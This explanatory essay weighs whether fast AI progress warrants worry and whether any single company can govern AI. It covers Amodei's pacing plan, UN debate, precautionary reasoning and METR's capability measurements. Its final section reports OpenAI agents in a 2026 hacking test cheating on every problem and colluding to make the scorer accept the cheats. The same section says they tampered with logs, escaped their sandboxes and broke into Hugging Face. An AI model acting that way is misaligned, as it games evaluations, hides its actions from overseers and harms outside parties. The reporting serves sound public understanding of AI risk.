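# Whether AI progress warrants worry about society, and whether any one company can govern AI well

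## The two claims and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. A few companies build the most capable systems, and the speed at which those systems improve has led to a public argument about two claims. The first is that fast progress in AI gives good reason to worry about society, and that the worry deserves a serious hearing. The second is that no single company can govern AI well, so the whole industry and the public must take part. Governing here means deciding which systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and for whose use.

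People often make the two claims together, but neither follows from the other. Someone may worry a great deal about AI and still think that each company can govern its own models well. It is also possible to find talk of catastrophe overblown and still object to a few firms deciding what chatbots tell people about politics.

A person can also hold the claim about worry without thinking disaster likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds it while believing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay at the centre of the dispute. The claim about companies moves from the premise that no company can govern AI well alone to the conclusion that the public must join in. That conclusion needs further argument, because several companies together might manage it, or a government might manage it without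 much help from companies or the public.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. News reports often call these companies "frontier labs". An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as running programs, visiting websites or exchanging messages with other agents. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's harmful actions. Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets, checks and enforces for itself.

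Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, defines it more broadly, as requiring a model's actions to match human values as well as intentions. The difference matters to the argument about companies because a model could do exactly what its developer intends while most of the people it affects want something else.

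### How the dispute came to a head

Neither claim was new in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that governments could not leave AI development "solely to private sector actors" (*AI Safety and Corporate Power*). An open letter that year called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei thought then that a pause made little sense, because nobody could say how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

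In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, Amodei explains why he now wants to slow down. He writes that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could do catastrophic harm, and he thinks such capability might be six to twelve months away.

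His remedy is pacing: slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would go on training models but would take the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators (outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access) the means to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
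2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Amodei argues that today's models are worth studying in a way that those of 2023 were not, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also gives a political reason for the extra time: society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and public deliberation is slow.

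Several of his competitors agreed within days. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, wrote "Dario is right." Huamani reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Hassabis had proposed a standards body for frontier AI earlier in the year.

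This agreement was limited. Altman firmly committed only to evaluators, the one step a company can take without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added a qualification that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little to address Amodei's main concern, recursive self-improvement, which happens inside a company. An unreleased model can still help build the next one.

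Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that every company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its own models safely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were necessary. Both thought each company should decide for itself how fast to develop AI, though neither defended recklessness. Their view directly contradicts the claim about companies, but only indirectly contradicts the claim about worry.

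Some critics outside the industry accepted the danger but distrusted those warning about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Amodei's concern genuine but calls it a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also grants him some benevolent intentions but predicts that the plan would protect large incumbents such as Anthropic from newer competitors.

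Resistance also came from the two countries whose cooperation the plan most needs. President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given some basis for that charge by presenting pacing as compatible with keeping the United States ahead.

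Neither government's position was quite as absolute as those lines suggest. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, visiting the White House on 24 September, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The sequel puts more emphasis on legislation in his plan, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

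### The Security Council session of 23 September

Ten days after the essay appeared, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. Amodei and Altman spoke, and both went further on the claim about companies than they had in their essays and posts.

Amodei told the Council that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company" and was industry-wide and global in scale, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). He asked for common global standards for testing models and a way to notify countries of serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also pledged that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. This pledge is in slight tension with the rest of the speech because it leaves Anthropic to judge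 how much slowing is necessary.

Altman said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if it concentrated power in a few hands. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He then added that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that he also said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions.

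Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was less willing to accept the companies' account of their situation. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he published afterwards, he says that the race between companies results from their choices and that they could slow down if they wished, but adds, "However, we shouldn't count on it." He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and developers to show independent experts that a system is safe both before training it and before releasing it.

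Altman partly agreed about the race. He told the Council that companies had slowed down on their own before and would again, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*.

The governments divided much as they had the week before. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were right to tell the world that it could not leave them to prevent disaster. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…*). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for better regulation and more cooperation across borders. The session ended without an international agreement or a common limit on pace (RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

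### Four things "no single company can get it right" might mean

Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Karpf all say something close to this sentence, but they do not all mean the same thing. It can express at least four claims, which need different evidence.

The sentence may mean that a company cannot make its rivals safe, which is mostly what Amodei means. A company controls only its own models, so if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the others cannot prevent it by being careful. This would be true even of a perfectly honest and skilled company. This is why Amodei prefers regulation that covers every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate.

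He does think that a careful company can influence the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But this influence is not guaranteed to work, and how much it achieves is an empirical question.

Karpf worries instead that a company cannot be relied on to hold itself to its promises. He writes that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Bengio raises a similar concern when he warns against counting on a voluntary slowdown. This version of the claim depends on how companies behave. It would be weaker if a company had long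 kept its promises even when doing so hurt it, and stronger if the company had quietly revised them.

A third possibility is that a company does not know enough. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wanted broad representation from countries and academic fields as well as the industry. Musk suggested that competitors with a week or two to examine a new model could find problems that its maker had missed. But a company's lack of knowledge is a reason to consult more widely and does not settle who should decide. Musk also doubts that an official without deep technical understanding can tell whether a model is fit for release. Kratsios applied the same argument to the UN. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express report *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

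Finally, the sentence may mean that a company lacks legitimacy, the right to decide for others, regardless of how well it decides. Altman makes this point in his remarks on worldviews and on San Francisco, as does Bengio in his line that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". Amodei had conceded something like it a year earlier. When an interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). This objection would apply even to a company that had never made a mistake. It needs a limit, however, because every business makes some choices that affect outsiders, and nobody expects a vote on all of them.

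It helps to keep these concerns apart because Zuckerberg's reply addresses only some of them. If incentives and legal liability do push every company towards safety, there is less reason to worry about rivals or broken promises, but that doesn't settle who has the right to decide.

A hypothetical company has promised never to release a model that hides its mistakes. It finds this fault in its newest model, delays the release for six months, loses a large contract as a result, and lets outside researchers confirm the repair. It has kept its promise and was competent enough to find and fix the fault. But during those six months a rival releases a model with the same fault and customers switch to it, so the public faces the danger anyway. The company then releases its repaired model with a policy, written by a dozen employees, on how to answer questions about abortion in every country where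 it operates. The policy may be thoughtful and well informed, but people in those countries could still fairly ask who gave those employees the job of writing it.

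## When worry about a technology is warranted

Worry about an outcome is warranted when a person's evidence supports a real chance of serious harm to something worth protecting, even if the outcome is unlikely or never happens.

Philosophers who study emotions call a fear fitting when the danger is real, and warranted when the evidence gives good reason to think it is. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, describes an investor whose broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, just as the phone battery dies. The money is already either lost or safe, so no danger lies ahead, but the investor still has good reason to be afraid. Similarly, if AI never causes a disaster, that alone will not show that worry in 2026 was unwarranted, because people could only go on the evidence they had.

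Worry can also be warranted when you don't expect the bad outcome. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines a lottery with 1,000 slips of paper, one of which has your name on it. If someone draws that slip, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. You can be 99.9% sure of escaping and still have good reason to be anxious. So expecting AI to go well doesn't make it unreasonable to worry about it.

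Fritz points out that cancer, war, unemployment and identity theft all pass the same test, and that anyone who worried about everything that merits worry would be miserable. A warranted worry about AI therefore doesn't necessarily deserve attention ahead of other worries. Its priority depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and whether anyone can do something about it.

In this sense, warranted worry is a judgement about evidence. A person can make it calmly, and being frightened doesn't make it correct. It is also separate from advocating a particular measure. Someone may share Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement but oppose his plan because they expect it to fail.

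### Harms to users and harms to everyone else

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. Five harms matter most in deciding whether worry is warranted.

Loss of control is the malfunction with the highest stakes, and it could harm people who have never used AI. Misuse also mostly hurts people who had no part in choosing the model, such as patients when criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers. The same would be true for victims of a biological weapon that a model helped a novice build.

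Economic disruption can help some people and hurt others, since a firm can gain from the same decision that puts a copywriter out of work. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how large the losses will be. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments gain control over things everyone depends on. Derek Levine, in an opinion piece for Asia Times, considers this a more serious risk than loss of control. He fears that a handful of companies and states will control how people get information, while AI systems give different people different answers to the same question. He proposes competition and transparency as the remedy, and opposes slowing AI down. People with warranted worries about AI can therefore want opposite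 policies.

Loss of human agency, meaning a reduced ability to make informed choices and act on them, affects users first. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust a system's output without checking it. The harm extends to others when a doctor, judge or civil servant stops checking.

A user who gets bad code from a model can complain or switch to another product. People outside the transaction can't, and the customer may have little reason to pay to protect them. So the worry is about society, and good products alone can't address it.

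### A hearing, preparation and restraint

A warranted worry may support any of three conclusions, and they need rising amounts of evidence.

The least demanding conclusion is that capable people should spend time checking the worry. Hopster finds that scholars of precaution, who disagree about much else, agree that the threat must at least be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Meeting this standard requires a believable account of how the harm could come about, but not a precise probability.

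Preparation means taking measures that would help if the harm came and would waste little money or effort if it didn't, such as testing models, reporting incidents or protecting power grids against attack. This requires at least a rough idea of the risk and some reason to think the measures work.

Restraint means delaying, limiting or forbidding something that people want to do. Its supporters need evidence that it would reduce the risk, that no less burdensome measure would work as well, and that the lost benefits and new dangers would not outweigh the gain. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators are a form of preparation, while limits on the pace of development are restraint. Justifying the limits may therefore require stronger evidence than justifying the evaluators.

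Alan Randall's work on risk management, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, supports this ordering. He holds that stronger evidence of a more serious threat justifies a more powerful remedy, and that a remedy needs less evidence behind it if it is likely to produce more. This is another argument for evaluators, who could find out whether the worry is correct.

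The ordering also eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The ordering lets them start preparing before they have the evidence to justify restraint.

### What a precaution is worth

A simple rule makes these judgements more exact. Let p be the chance of the harm, L its size in money and r the share of the risk that a measure would remove. If the measure costs C, it is worth taking when

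p × r × L > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of an AI-assisted attack that does $300 billion of damage, and that a testing programme would remove 10% of that risk. Then 0.02 × 0.10 × $300 billion = $600 million, so the programme is worth anything up to $600 million. If r and L stay the same, the limit rises and falls in proportion to p:

| Chance of the harm (p) | Most that the programme is worth |
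|---|---|
| 0.2% | $60 million |
| 2% | $600 million |
| 10% | $3 billion |
| 20% | $6 billion |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the programme if it costs $50 million, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. If it costs $1 billion, only the more worried of the two should support it. Much of the argument about probabilities therefore matters only for expensive measures.

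The share r matters as much as p. A measure that removes none of the risk is worth nothing, however great the danger. People who argue for restraint often focus mostly on p, though r can be just as hard to establish.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones then adjusts for how well the spending works. His baseline assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half.

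In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified, even without counting future generations. If the risk is low and the spending is ineffective, the right amount can be zero. The figures for risk and effectiveness are assumptions, so the result can't be used to set a budget, but it does show that a 1% risk can justify a great deal of spending.

### Harm that nobody can undo

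When harm is irreversible, the loss L is larger because it continues and nobody can repair it. People also lose the chance to try something, learn that it was a mistake and stop.

Economists give this lost chance a value of its own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible choice deserves extra weight when people are uncertain now but may learn more later. A country that leaves a rain forest standing can still cut it down later, but it can hardly restore the forest after cutting it down.

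In another invented example, a company can release a system now for a benefit of $10 billion, with a 2% chance of a permanent loss of $300 billion. The expected loss is $6 billion, so releasing the system now is worth $4 billion on average. The company could instead test the system for a year, which would reveal for certain whether it is dangerous but reduce the benefit to $9 billion. It would then release the system only if it was safe, which has a 98% chance, so waiting is worth $8.82 billion on average, more than twice as much as releasing now.

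If the company could instead shut the system down at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to $20 billion, releasing it at once would be worth $9.6 billion and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the company learned nothing from the tests, because it would give up $1 billion and face the same risk a year later. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 fits this pattern, because he now thinks people would learn something from the extra time.

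### Tiny chances of vast harm

If L can be as large as anyone likes, the rule can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks a man for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. The man puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in his wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over.

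Almost everyone thinks he has made a mistake, but it is hard to say exactly where. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose post *Pascal's Mugging* named the problem, wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution. One reply is that refusing might bring an equally vast reward with an equally tiny probability, so the two cancel out. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who avoids the natural objection that magic is absurd. He asks for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, which any everyday act has some minute chance of affecting.

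Some critics think that warnings about AI work the same way. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* answers that the case for working on such risks is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, where one ballot is also very unlikely to decide the result. That answer works for Jones's argument, which assumes a 1% risk and counts only people who are already alive, so its conclusion does not depend on a tiny probability or an astronomical number of future lives. It does not work for an argument that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving trillions of future people justifies a ban on AI, which depends on both and deserves the same suspicion as the mugger. The same goes for a measure whose own effect on the risk, r, is tiny.

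### Risks on both sides

The precautionary principle, the formal version of "better safe than sorry", has weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Bengio's demand that developers show a system to be safe before they train it is close to the Wingspread version.

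Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. The objection applies easily to AI, since slowing down might delay a cure or let a less careful rival take the lead, and carrying on might lead to loss of control.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, for example, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. These habits could make people worry too much about AI, but also too little, since nobody can remember a catastrophic loss of control. He does accept that even a small chance of disaster can justify spending money to prevent it.

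Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. He starts from a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four conditions under which Gardiner would use it:

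1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet, because a patient waiting for a treatment, for example, may care a great deal about what faster progress could bring. A one-year delay comes much closer to meeting it than a permanent ban, because most of the benefits would still arrive. Maximin also provides no basis for choosing between slowing down and carrying on if both have the same worst case, as they would if a rival went ahead and lost control of its own system.

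Other philosophers doubt that any single rule can determine when to take precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the varied precautions used in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) extends proofs that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other standards of good decision-making, even when the probabilities are unknown. These are good reasons not to treat precaution as a formula, but weaker reasons to reject the Rio Declaration's modest point that uncertainty alone does not excuse inaction.

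Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein's objection with a consistency test, under which a precaution fails if the principle that supports it would also forbid it. Supporters of a slowdown would therefore have to judge its dangers by the same standard. Steel also looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many had led to no regulation, or to mild and reversible steps such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in acting on real threats had often done serious and lasting harm. This record supports preparation more clearly than restraint, since holding back a technology that might cure diseases could do far more harm than requiring a warning label.

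### The price of waiting

Bostrom, who wrote the mugging dialogue, has since made the strongest case that delaying a technology can do harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

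This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety work that reduces the risk over time, some delay is best in many of his cases, usually less than ten years. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is within that range, although Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

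*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a very different limit. It assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, discounts future benefits by 3% a year and gives extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. On those assumptions, society should develop AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. People who agree completely about how dangerous AI is could still set limits this far apart because they value the possible gains differently.

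In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and ignores what most of them would choose. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live 1,000 years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the risk.

How much is lost by waiting also depends on how quickly safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% and reach every level of capability no more than a year late. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In one plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes normal development while still giving spare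 computing power to safety. Even at the lowest research productivity that lets this plan meet both limits, it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model's central assumption, no plan can meet both limits, and Gan notes that regulators would have to write the rules before knowing whether productivity is that low.

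## How fast AI is advancing, and whether control keeps up

The argument that fast progress gives good reason to worry has three premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast.
2. The means of controlling AI systems are growing more slowly.
3. The gap between the two can do serious harm to society.

The argument fails without its second premise. Airliners became much faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, but they also became much safer because engineers and regulators found better ways to keep them in the air. Control of AI includes the tests that reveal what a system can do, the barriers that keep it where its developers want it, and the defences of everyone it might harm.

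### How long a task an AI agent can finish

The best-known measure of speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

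p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the probability of success p is one half. If b were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the agent wouldn't usually work alone for that long. Its success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks close to that length, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

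In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. A 27-fold increase over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised the horizon to 47 hours in that time.

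Part of the difference arises because a doubling time describes a trend across many models, while the calculation from 1 to 27 hours uses only the first and last figures. Both figures are approximate. If the first were 50 minutes, the increase would be five doublings, or one every four months.

A bigger difficulty is that the first and last figures come from different tests. METR had been running out of hard tasks. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took a person eight hours or more. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Results for strong models became very imprecise. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

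The new tasks can measure longer horizons, but they may also be easier or harder for AI for reasons unrelated to length. Some of the rise from 1 hour to 27 may come from the change of test, so the two figures can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down. The first premise doesn't depend on whether it has, since doubling every 4.2 months is about a sevenfold increase in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold.

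It is less clear how much these tasks resemble real work. METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most jobs, with precise instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on these tasks badly overstate what AI can do inside companies.

His evidence includes OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those four numbers gives a horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of 27 hours, but the growth since March still amounts to a doubling about every five months. Four numbers are too few to give a precise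 rate, but they suggest that performance on real work is far below METR's figures and is growing at a broadly similar pace.

Reliable performance has grown more slowly. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time increased much less between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This matters a lot to employers who want to delegate work without checking it.

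Progress has also been uneven across subjects. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in these fields because computers can check answers automatically. The speed-up may be weaker in other subjects.

### AI that helps to build AI

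Programming is the skill AI companies need most. If better models help companies build the next ones sooner, future growth could exceed today's rates.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall best guess was that the pace of progress had doubled, although Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible.

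CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. People still ran the research, and the models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training. METR also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

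Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

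A doubling of progress would imply a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power and on the efficiency of training methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
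2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery goes up with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies it by about ten.

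She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's employees told METR. Those using the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work deserve some suspicion. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The tools have improved enormously since, so the trial is little guide to how much AI helps now, but it is still good evidence that people are bad at judging this for themselves. The amount of code written is also an unreliable measure of productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity,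 according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

A fairer method is to time people on the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

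According to OpenAI's records, its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Taken together, this is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weaker evidence of how much. It is harder to say whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. Cotra calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year "naive", though she takes it seriously. The extrapolation could fail if ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds labour, or if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Even a steady doubling affects control, because each model arrives sooner and people have less time to check it before it helps to build the next.

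### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The incident that Amodei cites in his call for a slowdown began when OpenAI ran several of its models, with reduced safeguards, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, AI agents had found a way to cheat on all the problems they had been set. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unauthorised message board.

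OpenAI says that during a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Keeping new capabilities from the public, as Musk suggested companies could do, would therefore not have prevented it.

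OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published 91 pages the same day. The three independent investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their account therefore has a firmer public basis than METR's later findings on Anthropic.

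One reassuring interpretation is that the agents hacked to get a high score. They were taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards, and everything they are known to have done fits that aim. The damage was small, and this interpretation doesn't require that they wanted power or meant Hugging Face any harm.

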